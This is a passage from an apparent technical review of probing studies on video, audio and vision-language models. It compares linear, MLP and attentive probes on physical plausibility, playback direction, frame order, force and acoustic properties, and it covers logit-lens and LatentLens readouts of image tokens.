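On IntPhys2, VideoMAE ranks last with a linear probe and first with an attentive one. The source of the attentive probe's advantage varies. For V-JEPA on MVP, the MLP probe achieves 40 of the 47.5 points that the attentive probe gains over the linear one, using the same averaged vector as the linear probe. The average must therefore contain most of the relevant information in a form that a linear probe cannot use. For VideoMAE on IntPhys2, the MLP probe adds only 4 points, and nearly all the gain comes with access to the individual tokens.

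The IntPhys2 test set has only 51 scenes, so each one changes the score by about 2 points, and V-JEPA 2's attentive score had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across the three runs. Such variation could explain VideoMAE's lead over V-JEPA 2, but VideoMAE's gain of 42.5 points is far too large to be noise. When Punzo and colleagues compared V-JEPA and VideoMAE encoders of equal size, most of the differences were not statistically significant. LTX-Video had the lowest attentive scores even though its best result could be chosen from 40 combinations of depth and noise level.

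Early layers generally gave the weakest results. With an MLP probe, V-JEPA 2 scored 51.6 per cent on MVP a quarter of the way through its layers and 86.3 per cent at the last layer. Larger versions of a model did not consistently do better.

### How much of the gain depends on order

To test whether the probes relied on temporal information, Punzo and colleagues changed the test clips without retraining the probes. They either shuffled the frames or repeated one random frame for the whole clip. These results are percentages from a single training run, so the scores on normal clips differ slightly from the averages above.

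| Model and dataset | Test clips | Linear | MLP | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, MVP | Normal | 48.7 | 87.3 | 95.1 |
| V-JEPA, MVP | Shuffled | 34.8 | 38.9 | 72.1 |
| V-JEPA, MVP | One frame repeated | 5.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| VideoMAE, IntPhys2 | Normal | 35.3 | 35.3 | 76.5 |
| VideoMAE, IntPhys2 | Shuffled | 19.6 | 13.7 | 52.9 |
| VideoMAE, IntPhys2 | One frame repeated | 9.8 | 13.7 | 17.6 |

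All the probes need more than a single frame, but most of the attentive probe's advantage over the linear probe remains when the frames are shuffled. The advantage falls from 46 points to 37 on V-JEPA, and from 41 to 33 on VideoMAE. It therefore depends much more on having several frames than on having them in the right order. This is plausible for some of the violations, because a clip where a ball is red in some frames and blue in others is impossible in any order. For V-JEPA 2.1 on IntPhys2, shuffling did not change the attentive score.

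The drops probably overstate how much order matters, because neither the encoders nor the probes were trained on shuffled clips. Training a probe on shuffled clips would give a better estimate of what it can recover without order.

The team also retrained the attentive probe on labels shuffled at random within each pair or scene. V-JEPA's score on MVP fell from 95.1 to 10.1 per cent, and its score on individual clips was 50.6 per cent. VideoMAE's score on IntPhys2 fell from 76.5 to 13.7 per cent. The gain passes this test, but even a probe that relied on artefacts of the dataset would almost certainly have fallen to chance, as it would with the shuffled labels that Chandhok and colleagues used.

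### Forwards or backwards

Playback direction is harder to guess from appearance, because every clip has a reversed version with the same frames. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained attentive probes on about 169,000 short clips, half of them reversed. They tested the probes on clips of irreversible events, each shown in both directions. People score 89.2 per cent on this test.

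| Encoder | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL's encoder | 50.7 |
| V-JEPA, larger version | 88.8 |
| InternVideo2, before language alignment | 81.1 |
| InternVideo2, after language alignment | 49.5 |

DINOv2's score follows from the pouring example. DINOv2 encodes frames separately and the probe pools tokens by content alone, so a clip and its reversal get the same answer, which is right for exactly one of them. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder works in nearly the same way. It merges frames in pairs, and *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) measured no attention between the pairs. The encoder also applies nearly identical filters to the two frames in a pair (cosine similarity 0.996). Both scores therefore reflect how the encoders are built, not whether the frames contain clues to direction.

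InternVideo2 is more informative because it combines information across frames and only its training changed between the two measurements. In the second stage, it was trained to match videos and images with text, much as CLIP is. Probe accuracy rises rapidly from about the fifth layer both before and after this stage, but after it, accuracy drops sharply beyond layer 25 and ends at chance. A larger model with 6 billion parameters shows the same decline.

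The aligned encoder retains some information about direction. Han and colleagues connected it to a language model through an MLP that kept all 16 time steps, then fine-tuned the MLP and the language model to judge direction. Accuracy reached 73.1 per cent, and 82.6 per cent with a different language model and more training data. These results may differ from the probe's because the language model receives the tokens in order, while the probe has only the order information contained in the tokens themselves.

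The connector also affects accuracy. With the unaligned encoder and 256 tokens per clip, accuracy was 92.0 per cent when the connector kept all 16 time steps and 78.8 per cent when it merged them into 4. Accuracy was near chance with a Q-Former, a connector that summarises a clip with a fixed number of learned queries. The best fine-tuned system in the study reached 98.1 per cent, above both the human score and the 81.1 per cent from the probe on the same encoder.

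Sethuraman and colleagues used linear probes to detect playback direction at different stages of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. They used 1,300 clips and their reversals, keeping each pair together in either the training or the test set. The probe scored 73.1 per cent at the encoder and 71.3 per cent after the connector. Inside the language model, it scored 66.2 per cent at layer 3, 67.9 at layer 9, 51.4 at layer 18 and 53.0 at layer 26.

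The encoder result appears to contradict the 50.7 per cent that Han and colleagues found for the same encoder, but the two studies used different datasets and different probe inputs. Sethuraman and colleagues averaged the tokens within each time step and joined the averages end to end. As in the pouring example, this gives the probe the order of the frames. If the encoder does not combine information across time steps, it was the linear probe that compared the early and late frames. The result shows that the frame vectors contain enough information to determine direction, but not that the encoder has already computed it.

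Within the language model, the probe used only the last visual token, which can attend to the whole clip, so the drop after layer 9 reflects a fair comparison between layers. Sethuraman and colleagues attribute the drop to learned expectations overriding the visual evidence, which would fit models' tendency to describe reversed videos as running forwards. But the information could also have moved to the text tokens, as Rajaram and colleagues concluded for images in LLaVA-NeXT, or remained at other visual tokens. A linear probe on one token cannot rule out either possibility.

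### Frame identity and slot

Some probes predict where a frame comes in a clip. A high score does not by itself show that the model follows the order of events. In a normal clip, a frame's original place matches its position in the input, so a probe that detects only the input position will score just as well.

Rahman shuffled frames to separate a frame's moment in the event from its input slot. If a four-frame clip enters in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the first slot contains frame 3. For that slot, a probe that has learned to recognise moments should output 3, and one that has learned to read slots should output 1. The study trained probes on the averaged tokens of each frame in normal clips, then tested them on altered clips. It also changed the position indices, the numbers attention uses to compute the relative positions of tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Chance is about 9 for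 Qwen3-VL and 4 for Molmo2, another open vision-language model.

| Input | Qwen3-VL-4B, original frame | Qwen3-VL-4B, slot | Molmo2-4B, original frame | Molmo2-4B, slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal clip | 83.0 | 83.0 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Shuffled frames | 1.3 | 80.0 | 2.3 | 40.2 |
| Shuffled frames with their original indices | 13.9 | 21.6 | 30.8 | 4.0 |
| Normal frames with shuffled indices | 20.1 | 20.1 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

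When only the frames change places, both probes still predict the slot. So the 83 per cent for Qwen3-VL is not evidence that the model recognises which moment a frame shows. In Molmo2, the probe's predictions mostly follow the position index. Changing the indices in Qwen3-VL badly disrupts the probe's predictions, but they follow the indices less closely than in Molmo2.

The language model in Qwen3-VL-4B makes slot information much easier to decode in its middle layers. A slot probe scored 27 per cent on the input to layer 3 and 84 per cent by layer 20. This is compatible with the decline that Sethuraman and colleagues found over a similar range of layers in Qwen2.5-VL, because a reversed clip has the same slots as a forward one, so even a perfect slot probe could not detect reversal.

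Rahman then tested which source of order affects the answers by reversing the frames while keeping the forward clip's position indices. On questions about the direction of movement, Qwen3-VL-4B gave the answer for the reversed clip 61 per cent of the time and the forward answer 6 per cent of the time. Molmo2-4B gave the reversed answer 5 per cent of the time and the forward answer 62 per cent of the time. When the indices matched the reversed frames, both models usually gave the reversed answer, at 63 and 65 per cent, so changing the indices alone flipped Molmo2's answers. The two models' similar TempCompass scores, 71.0 and 72.8 per cent, do not reveal this difference. Such mismatched inputs never occur in normal use, so the test shows what the models can rely on but not how often they will fail.

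### Speeding up or slowing down

Luan and colleagues used probes to classify 164 real clips as showing acceleration or deceleration, a distinction that depends on how far something moves between frames. They ran the probes before and after fine-tuning the language models on 4,000 synthetic clips, with the vision encoders frozen. The synthetic data paired many of the motions with their reversals, so that the unordered frames gave no clue to the label.

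The team probed the last token, where the model produces its answer, and the video tokens. They averaged the video tokens within each time step and joined the averages in order. They also made each model choose between the two labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The video-token figures come from the middle layers for the Qwen models and are the best reported for Molmo2.

| Model | Video tokens, before | Video tokens, after | Forced choice, after |
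|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84 | 87 | 90 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80 | 85 | 84 |
| Molmo2-8B | 61 | 86 | 90 |

In Qwen3.5-9B before fine-tuning, a probe on the last token also reached 83 per cent accuracy at layer 4, but only 60 per cent at the final layer, and the model's forced-choice accuracy was 52 per cent. After fine-tuning, probe accuracy on the last token remained at 85 per cent through the final layers. Training therefore seems to have made an existing signal available for the answer. In Molmo2, the signal was weak before training and strong afterwards.

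A baseline probe on Molmo2's frozen input features scored only 53 per cent, even though it received the frames in order. Joining the frames end to end did not make acceleration linearly decodable, so the 86 per cent after training must reflect processing in the language model. With 164 clips, each figure is uncertain by about 7 points either way, much less than the 33-point difference between them.

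It is less clear whether the models use the directions the probes found. Removing up to 16 of these directions changed the forced choice by at most 1.2 points, compared with about 0.6 for random directions. The models may hold the same information elsewhere, or the probes may have found a correlated signal that the models don't use.

### Force, and the work a probe does

Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026), in *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, used a deliberately simple probe to test whether video activations reveal how hard a person or robot is pushing or pulling. It applies the same linear function to every token in a time step and keeps the largest result:

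u(t) = max over k of (w·z(t, k) + b)

Here z(t, k) is token k at time t, and u(t) is the predicted force on a standardised scale. The probe cannot compare time steps, so any information about change over time must already be in the tokens.

The table gives results on RH20T, a set of robot recordings with measured forces. The contact detection score is an AUC, where 0.5 is chance. Tracking is the average correlation between predicted and measured force during a contact, and R² measures how well the probe predicts the amount of force.

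| Model | Contact detection | Tracking | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, single images | 0.748 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 0.759 | 0.192 | 0.071 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.755 | 0.203 | 0.133 |

Probes on DINOv3's single-image features detect contact about as well as probes on the video encoders. Much of this performance may come from the task itself, since a baseline that used only the average force for each task scored 0.678. The video encoders are better for tracking changes in force. The probe cannot combine frames, so this advantage comes from the activations, although the video encoders also differ from DINOv3 in their training data and objectives.

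As with any linear probe, a low score may reflect the probe's limits. Tristram and colleagues improved tracking from 0.19 to 0.33 by fine-tuning V-JEPA on force labels, but this changed the encoder, so the gain does not show how much information the original activations contained.

An attentive probe has the opposite weakness because it may calculate the property itself, for instance by comparing an object's position in different frames when the encoder recorded only the positions. If it outperforms a linear probe on new clips, the encoder's tokens contain usable information that the linear probe missed. The 95 per cent that Punzo and colleagues obtained from V-JEPA is therefore strong evidence that its activations preserve the information needed to judge plausibility in those videos. It doesn't show whether V-JEPA had already computed plausibility. Testing that would require training the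 same attentive probe on an untrained copy of V-JEPA and on an encoder that processes each frame separately, and the study included neither control.

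## Trained probes on sound and speech

Sound unfolds over time, as video does, so probes on it raise the same questions about order and pooling. Sound is also harder to separate than objects in a photograph, which usually occupy different patches and can be cropped out, because everything in a recording adds up to one wave. When someone says "I am so happy" in a kitchen, the same samples carry the words, the speaker's identity, accent and mood, the pitch and loudness of the voice, the hum of the fridge and the echo of the room.

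### Reading one property through another

A probe for emotion might succeed on that recording just by detecting the word "happy". Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, measure how far models' answers depend on anything besides the words. A text-to-speech program reads each transcript aloud, once in a female voice and once in a male one, which keeps the words but replaces the voice and removes background sound. The gain from the original recording is

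S = accuracy on the original recording − accuracy on the synthetic readings

On questions about stress, intonation and comparisons within a recording, S averaged 3.1 points across 19 open models and was 26.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comparing original recordings with synthetic readings would also work for probes. If an emotion probe scores as well on the synthetic readings as on the originals, its score comes from the words.

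Another solution is to hold the words fixed. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, used recordings of four people saying the same sentences in seven styles, such as happy, sad, laughing and whispering. Linear probes on late layers of four models' audio encoders identified the style with 82 to 85 per cent accuracy, against 14.3 per cent by chance, when each probe was tested on a speaker left out of its training. One of the four models, Whisper, only transcribes speech. The other three, when asked to describe the tone, named the right style 19.7 to 53.7 per cent of the time. Chroma-4B labelled "Go to hell!" angry in all seven styles, including laughing. Scoring accounts for part of the gap, since Qwen2.5-Omni described some sad speech as "sleepy", which counted as wrong.

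Koduru and colleagues also measured whether the tone a model reports follows the text or the style. NMI below is normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other:

leakage = NMI(tone, text) / (NMI(tone, text) + NMI(tone, style))

Leakage was 0.977 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.844 for Chroma and 0.272 for Qwen2.5-Omni. However, there are far more sentences than styles, which inflates these ratios. When the team grouped the sentences into seven clusters, the figures fell to 0.787, 0.318 and 0.020. The models stay in the same order, but Chroma's lower figure no longer supports the claim that it mostly follows the text.

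Probes can also use shortcuts other than words. Men's voices are lower on average, so a pitch probe can partly succeed by detecting gender. Angry speech tends to be loud, so an anger probe can rely on loudness. If all the dog barks in a dataset come from one microphone, a probe can learn to detect the microphone instead of the barking. Splitting the data by speaker or by original recording removes some of these shortcuts, but it does not remove correlations that hold for speakers in general.

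### Which stretch of sound a token covers

Probing for a speech sound requires knowing which tokens contain it. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, Shruthi B. S. and colleagues, 2026) describes how to match sounds to tokens in Gemma-4-12B. The model takes audio sampled 16,000 times a second and cuts it into frames of 640 samples (40 milliseconds), one per token. Counting from zero, token i covers samples 640i to 640i + 639.

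The recordings come from TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences in which annotators marked the sample where each speech sound starts and ends. Each token gets the label of the sound that covers most of it, along with a purity score:

purity = (samples covered by that sound) / 640

Token 10, for example, covers samples 6,400 to 7,039. If an "s" changes to a "t" at sample 6,900, the "s" covers 500 of the 640 samples, so the token gets the label "s" and a purity of 0.78. The main probe used only tokens with a purity of at least 0.80, about 70 per cent of the total. A second probe used every token that wasn't silence and scored about the same (0.649 against 0.646). Most tokens are in both sets, though, so the similar scores are little evidence of how well the probe handles tokens that straddle a boundary.

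One missing token would shift every later label by 40 milliseconds, a large part of a short speech sound, so the team checked that the number of tokens in the first recording matched its length. They also left out written prompts, because text before the audio could affect the audio tokens.

In a model with a separate audio encoder, these windows are a less reliable guide to what each token contains, because a token that nominally covers an "s" may also contain information about the vowel after it. Gemma's layers are causal, so its tokens can't contain information about later audio.

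### A model without an audio encoder

Many layer-wise probing studies of speech have used encoders from 2020 to 2022, such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, which learn from unlabelled recordings. According to Rahul and colleagues' summary of those studies, early layers retain local acoustic detail, speech sounds, prosody and speaker traits are easier to decode from middle layers, and later layers tend to reflect linguistic content or the training task. In most audio language models, probing only the language model can't show whether the acoustic processing happened there or in the encoder.

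Gemma-4-12B avoids the problem because it passes each frame through a single linear projection and does all further processing in the 48 layers of its language model. The team probed the projection's output (layer 0) and all 48 layers on 4,620 recordings. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The baseline always predicts the most common class or the average value.

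| Property | Measure | Peak layer | Score at peak | Baseline | Layers within 5% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch (log frequency) | R² | 4 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 3–4 |
| Loudness (log energy) | R² | 5 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 2–7 |
| Speaker, among 462 known ones | Accuracy | 6 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 3–8 |
| Voiced or unvoiced | F1 | 7 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 2–13 |
| Speaker's gender | F1 | 8 | 0.998 | 0.41 | 1–33 |
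| Dialect region, of 8 | F1 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 8–10 |
| Speech sound, of 57 | F1 | 11 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 8–11 |
| Start of a word | F1 | 11 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 8–12 |
| Start of a word or sound change within one | F1 | 11 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 9–12 |

At layer 0, R² for pitch was −0.02 because turning a waveform upside down doesn't change its pitch. A linear probe outputs w·x + b for a waveform x and −w·x + b for the inverted waveform −x, and these average to b whatever the pitch is. If both versions are about equally common, the probe can do no better than predict the mean pitch. The model needs nonlinear steps to make pitch linearly decodable, and four layers are enough.

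The peaks come in a similar order to those in speech encoders, with acoustic properties before speech sounds. The exact order matters less, because the ranges overlap and each peak is the best of 49 scores. In models with encoders, much of this processing happens before the language model. Koduru and colleagues found that probe accuracy for speaking style rose to about 82 per cent inside Qwen2-Audio's encoder, fell to 79 per cent after the connector, and stayed at 78 to 80 per cent throughout the language model.

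In Gemma, many properties become hard to decode again. By layer 24, the score for speech sounds had dropped from 0.65 to 0.13, and speaker accuracy from 99.7 to 1.6 per cent. R² for loudness was 0.03 at the last layer. Pitch remained easier to decode, with an R² of 0.46 at layer 24, but part of that score could come from gender, which was still almost perfectly decodable there. Scoring the pitch probe within each speaker would separate pitch from gender.

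The evidence on gender in the last layer conflicts. Rahul and colleagues report a score of 0.998 there, although they summarise the near-peak range as ending at layer 33. Peng and colleagues, using different recordings, measured only 56.6 per cent at the last layer of Gemma-4 12B.

### Pitch, loudness and other physical properties

Rahul and colleagues did not ask Gemma any questions, so their study can't show whether its answers use what the probes found. *SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with models' answers on 12 physical properties of sound. In the recognition task, a model receives one four-second clip and chooses between two descriptions, such as high or low pitch. In the comparison task, it receives two clips in a row and chooses, for instance, the louder one. The differences are well above the smallest that people can notice. Human listeners averaged 91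 per cent. The best of 36 systems, Qwen3-Omni, averaged 72 per cent, and about half were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The team trained probes on the final output of eight models' audio encoders. The table shows recognition accuracy in per cent for two of the models.

| Property | Qwen2-Audio, probe | Qwen2-Audio, answer | Qwen3-Omni, probe | Qwen3-Omni, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
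| Pitch | 96 | 52 | 94 | 90 |
| Brightness | 98 | 49 | 88 | 83 |
| Loudness | 82 | 47 | 88 | 70 |
| Duration | 100 | 50 | 94 | 80 |
| Reverberation | 98 | 50 | 100 | 83 |
| In front or behind | 76 | 48 | 74 | 49 |
| Number of events | 52 | 47 | 58 | 99 |

Each probe had only 50 clips for training and 50 for testing, so a score of 60 could come from guessing. The gaps of 35 to 50 points for Qwen2-Audio in the first five rows are far too large to be due to chance. As in the image studies, though, only the probe had labelled examples. To judge whether a sound lasts longer than 2.4 seconds, the model must already represent how long 2.4 seconds is, while the probe learns the boundary from the clips.

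The direction result is doubtful for another reason. Qwen2-Audio's encoder takes single-channel audio, which lacks the differences between the sounds reaching each ear that help people locate a source. The probe may have learned some other difference between the recordings.

In the last row, the model outperforms the probe. Qwen3-Omni counts events almost perfectly, and the information can only have come through its encoder, so the probe must have missed it. The probes on this encoder also scored only 56 per cent for timbre and 58 per cent for background texture, while the model answered 75 and 98 per cent of the questions on these properties correctly. Sun and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck lies after the encoder. This is well supported for Qwen2-Audio on most of the simple acoustic properties, but Qwen3-Omni's average combines properties where the probe did much better than the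 model with others where it did much worse.

They also report that the probes did worse at comparison (53 to 64 per cent on average) than at recognition (69 to 75), and suggest that encoders lack a mechanism for comparing two stretches of sound. A simpler explanation is that the probe averages over the whole recording. As with a video and its reversal, swapping the two clips changes the right answer but hardly changes the probe's input, unless the encoder has marked their order. Peng and colleagues instead gave their probe the boundary between two utterances and the difference between the utterances' mean vectors, which changes sign when they swap places. The probe identified the higher-pitched utterance 88.0 per cent of the time at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-Omni's language model and 97.9 per cent at layer 4 of Gemma-4 12B. The models themselves answered 54.3 and 49.4 per cent of these questions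 correctly; guessing would give 50. Because the subtraction does part of the comparison, the result shows that pitch is available in each segment but doesn't show that the model has compared the two.

### Rising or falling

Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *VocalGrad*, test whether models can detect a change within one clip. They took 100 recordings of speech and altered one property over time, for example raising the volume from 18 decibels below the original to 18 above it. Every recording appears in rising and falling versions, so models cannot infer the label from the words or the speaker. The nine alterations include pitch, speaking speed, background noise and echo. People judged the direction correctly 94.4 per cent of the time. The best of five models, Kimi-Audio, scored 51.8 per cent, and adding four labelled examples to the prompt did not help. Some models gave the same answer to nearly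 every question. Audio Flamingo 3, for example, answered "increase" only 0.7 per cent of the time.

Ryu and Yanaka built the probe inputs by cutting each clip into 16 segments, averaging the audio tokens within each and joining the averages in order. They trained the probes on 12,000 clips per alteration, using speakers and sentences that did not appear in the test clips. For volume, noise and roughness, the probes could still decode the direction of the change almost perfectly at the end of the language model. For more than half of the alterations, accuracy was lower at the end of the language model than before it. Results were similar for probes at the position where the model produces its answer. Information about the change had reached that position by about layer 5, and then either lasted or faded.

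A further test on Kimi-Audio probed single tokens, with the audio before the question. At layer 1, accuracy averaged 86.5 per cent on the token that ends the first quarter of the clip, about 80 on those that end the second and third, and 92.9 on the last. Ryu and Yanaka do not explain this pattern, but the way they built the clips suggests a reason. Clips with rising volume go from quiet to loud, and clips with falling volume do the reverse, so a probe can tell them apart from the volume at either end without detecting any change. In the middle, the two kinds of clip are alike. This shortcut works less well for pitch, since a low start may just be a low voice, and the pitch signal did fade in the later layers.

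Ryu and Yanaka then fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on 10,800 clips per alteration, so the model had about as many labelled examples as the probe. They trained either the output layer alone or all the linear layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Alteration | Output layer only | All linear layers |
|---|---|---|
| Background noise | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Volume | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Clarity | 57.4 | 87.0 |
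| Pitch | 57.0 | 98.7 |
| Vibration | 53.3 | 99.2 |
| Distortion | 52.2 | 88.5 |

The first column adds less than it seems to. The output layer scores each word by multiplying the final activation h by that word's vector u, so the choice between the two answers depends on

(u(increase) − u(decrease))·h

This is a linear probe on the last layer. Training it on the same labels should succeed wherever the earlier probe did. The second column is more informative because it shows that the audio input contains enough information about pitch and vibration for the model to answer correctly once training changes the intermediate layers.

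### Whether the question tokens receive the sound

A model's answer can draw on the audio tokens directly, or on prompt tokens that already carry information from them. In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) probed the prompt tokens of four models whose input was two audio clips joined end to end. The models transcribed pairs of sentences and answered multiple-choice questions about pairs of spoken commands, pieces of music or everyday sounds. The questions were about what the two clips contained, in which order, and which clip contained a given item. The table shows word error rates for transcription and accuracy for spoken commands, in per cent. The probe figures are averages over the two clips at the best layer.

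| Model | Word errors, one clip | Word errors, joined | Answers, one clip | Answers, joined | Probe on prompt, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-Next | 1.7 | 1.9 | 96.7 | 43.7 | 80.5 |
| MiMo-Audio | 3.2 | 4.5 | 94.7 | 40.7 | 84.0 |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 97.7 | 56.0 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.4 | 1.5 | 98.0 | 88.7 | 77.8 |

The models transcribe joined clips almost as well as single ones, yet three of the four do far worse at answering questions about them. The prompt tokens still contain much of the information needed to answer. A question may require identifying both commands, and a probe that gets each right 80.5 per cent of the time would get both right about 65 per cent of the time if its errors were independent. That is well above the 43.7 per cent of questions that Audio-Flamingo-Next answered correctly. For music in Step-Audio-R1, a probe accuracy of 67.0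 per cent gives about 45 per cent by the same calculation, close to the model's 40.0 per cent, so information missing from the prompt tokens may explain most of these errors. Qwen3-Omni answers more accurately than its probe, so the probe must miss something the model uses.

Zhang and colleagues also used attention knockout on ordinary recordings. Transcription generally suffered most when answer tokens could not attend to the audio, while question answering was generally hurt most by blocking the route through the prompt tokens. A plausible but untested explanation is that transcription needs more of the audio. A transcript follows the recording word by word, so each step requires a new stretch of sound, and a handful of prompt tokens would have trouble holding all of it. A question usually concerns one or two facts, which the prompt tokens can collect before the answer begins. The knockout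 experiments did not cover the joined clips on which the models failed.

### Agreement with the image results

In studies of both audio and image models, encoders often supplied information that was missing from the answers, and connectors preserved most of it. Training the language model recovered much of the lost performance in both. Peng and colleagues trained small adapters in the layers where decodability fell (10 to 25 in Gemma and 2 to 11 in Qwen2.5-Omni). Across 11 properties, answers improved by about 27 points in each model, while probes on the last layer improved by only 6.7 and 11.0 points. The models had apparently learned to use information they already represented, although the training also gave them practice with the question formats.

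The two kinds of model also have similar strengths and weaknesses. Vision-language models name common objects well but have trouble telling whether circles overlap, and audio models transcribe speech almost perfectly but fail to detect a voice getting louder. Captions and transcripts, which make up much of the training text, record objects and words far more often than gaps between circles or changes in volume.

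The clearest difference from images is that low-level properties fade earlier inside the language model. In the image tests by Fu and colleagues, most readouts survived until the final layer, where a drop at the image tokens can't affect the answer. In Gemma, pitch, loudness and speech sounds fade about halfway through the network. The text tokens may already have taken up this information, but Ryu and Yanaka found that pitch and speaking speed also fade at the position that produces the answer. Pitch and loudness may fade because they help a model work out which words someone said and contribute little to predicting text after that. But fading can't fully explain poor answers. In one model Peng and colleagues studied, a probe on the last layer was 96.2 per cent accurate at identifying which word a speaker had drawn out, while the model itself answered correctly 37.1 per cent of the time.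 Guessing would get 25 per cent.

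## Reading image and audio tokens through the vocabulary

A trained probe needs labelled examples and detects only the properties its labels describe. A language model's output layer scores every word and word fragment in the vocabulary, so it already provides a readout with far more classes than such a probe. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for text models in 2020, applies that layer to intermediate activations. It needs no labels and returns words. If it returns "taxi" for an image patch showing a taxi, the model's internal state matches the word the model would use, which is the kind of correspondence that grounding requires.

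### The logit lens and its assumption

For an activation h, the lens computes

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here W is the output matrix, with one row per vocabulary item, and norm is the model's final normalisation, which some studies leave out. At the last layer, this is exactly the model's prediction of the next token. According to *AudioLens* (2025), the lens works at earlier layers because each layer adds to the activation, so a partly formed prediction can already be visible. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that the lens mainly assumes that intermediate activations use the same directions as the output vocabulary. The lens becomes unreliable in models whose representations rotate between layers.

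The assumption is harder to justify for image and audio tokens. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) explain in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* that the training loss applies only where the model produces text. An image token never has to predict a word, and training affects it only through the text tokens that attend to it. No other token uses its last-layer state, so that state gets no training signal, and any readable words there are a by-product of training the model to produce text.

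Even when the lens works, it may show what is likely to follow a token instead of what the token contains. When Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) applied it in *LatentLens* to an image patch containing the printed word "couch", it returned "es" and "potato", which continue the word.

### Early readings of image tokens

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) found that the lens works on image tokens more often than this argument suggests. They applied it to LLaVA-1.5 on 170 photographs with large objects. In the best layer for each photograph (on average about layer 26 of 33), the top word named the object at 23.7 per cent of the positions the object covered. The figure for Qwen2-VL-2B was only 6.5 per cent. Both figures are optimistic because the best layer was chosen separately for each image.

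They also tested whether LLaVA uses the tokens covering an object. Replacing these tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 in total, with an average image vector made the model fail 87 per cent of the object questions it had previously answered correctly. Replacing 40 random tokens had no effect. However, tokens with readable words do not always affect the output. In a picture of apples, number words appeared at background tokens, but replacing those tokens did not change the model's description.

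Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the lens to check captions for objects that are not in the picture. They defined the model's internal confidence in an object o as the highest probability the lens gives its name at any image token i and any layer l:

c(o) = max over i and l of p(o | h(i, l))

Real objects usually scored higher than invented ones. Using c(o) to detect invented objects gave a mean average precision 22 per cent higher in LLaVA-1.5 and 47 per cent higher in InstructBLIP than using the model's output probability for the word. If an object's name has several tokens, the method takes the highest probability among them, so a common word fragment can inflate the score.

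The team then edited the image tokens to remove objects from captions. With t as the activation for the object's name in text, they changed each image activation that had a positive dot product with t:

h′ = h − α (h·t / |t|²) t

In LLaVA, this removed 86.0 per cent of invented objects but only 6.9 per cent of real ones. The contrast is partly due to the method, because the team rejected settings that reduced the number of real objects in captions. They also used α = 3.5, which reverses the component along t and makes it 2.5 times as long, whereas α = 1 would remove it. The low rate for real objects fits the finding by Rajaram and colleagues that directions taken from text barely steer image tokens.

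The lens often works poorly on newer models. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki found that its maps of where Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents an object were often inaccurate. They attribute this to mixing between image and text tokens, but the causal mask prevents image tokens from attending to later text. A simpler explanation is that training never required these tokens to resemble words. The maps became much sharper when the researchers added a loss that, for an image of a cat, raises the probability of "cat" at patches inside the cat's bounding box and lowers it elsewhere.

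### Better reference points

Krojer and colleagues argue that image tokens should not be compared with the output matrix. Their method, LatentLens, runs about three million image captions through the language model and stores the activations of their words at several layers. It then finds the stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to an image token. A patch of a clock tower might match "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower. The team compared LatentLens with the logit lens and with the embedding lens, which finds the input word embeddings closest to an image token.

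Across 15 models, GPT-5 judged 68 per cent of image tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32 per cent with the embedding lens and 24 per cent with the logit lens. The criterion is lenient, since a token counts as interpretable if just one of five words is relevant, even if that word describes something elsewhere in the picture. Part of LatentLens's advantage may come from a better list of candidates, because it draws its words from captions, whereas the other lenses draw from the whole vocabulary and can return punctuation and word fragments.

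Image tokens entering the language model were often closest to text activations from layers 8 to 16 rather than from the first layers. This agrees with the evidence from vector lengths in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* and helps explain why comparisons with plain word embeddings miss so much. LatentLens worked even with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, although the connector was trained with them. The study did not test whether the words LatentLens found affect the model's answers.

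de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, instead build a readout from the model's own response to a question, such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?" They measure how the state that produces the answer changes when the object's image tokens change slightly, and average the result over a few images. The score for a word t is

z(t) = w(t) · J(v − v₀)

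where v is the mean of the object's tokens as they enter the language model, v₀ is its average over the sample images, J is the matrix of measured changes, and w(t) is the word's row in the output matrix. The table gives results for colour in Qwen3-VL-4B, in per cent. The probe and Decoder-as-a-Probe used 16 images for each of four colours.

| Readout | Accuracy, the four colours | Accuracy, other colours | Steering success, the four colours |
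|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | 51.7 | 25.5 | 6.8 |
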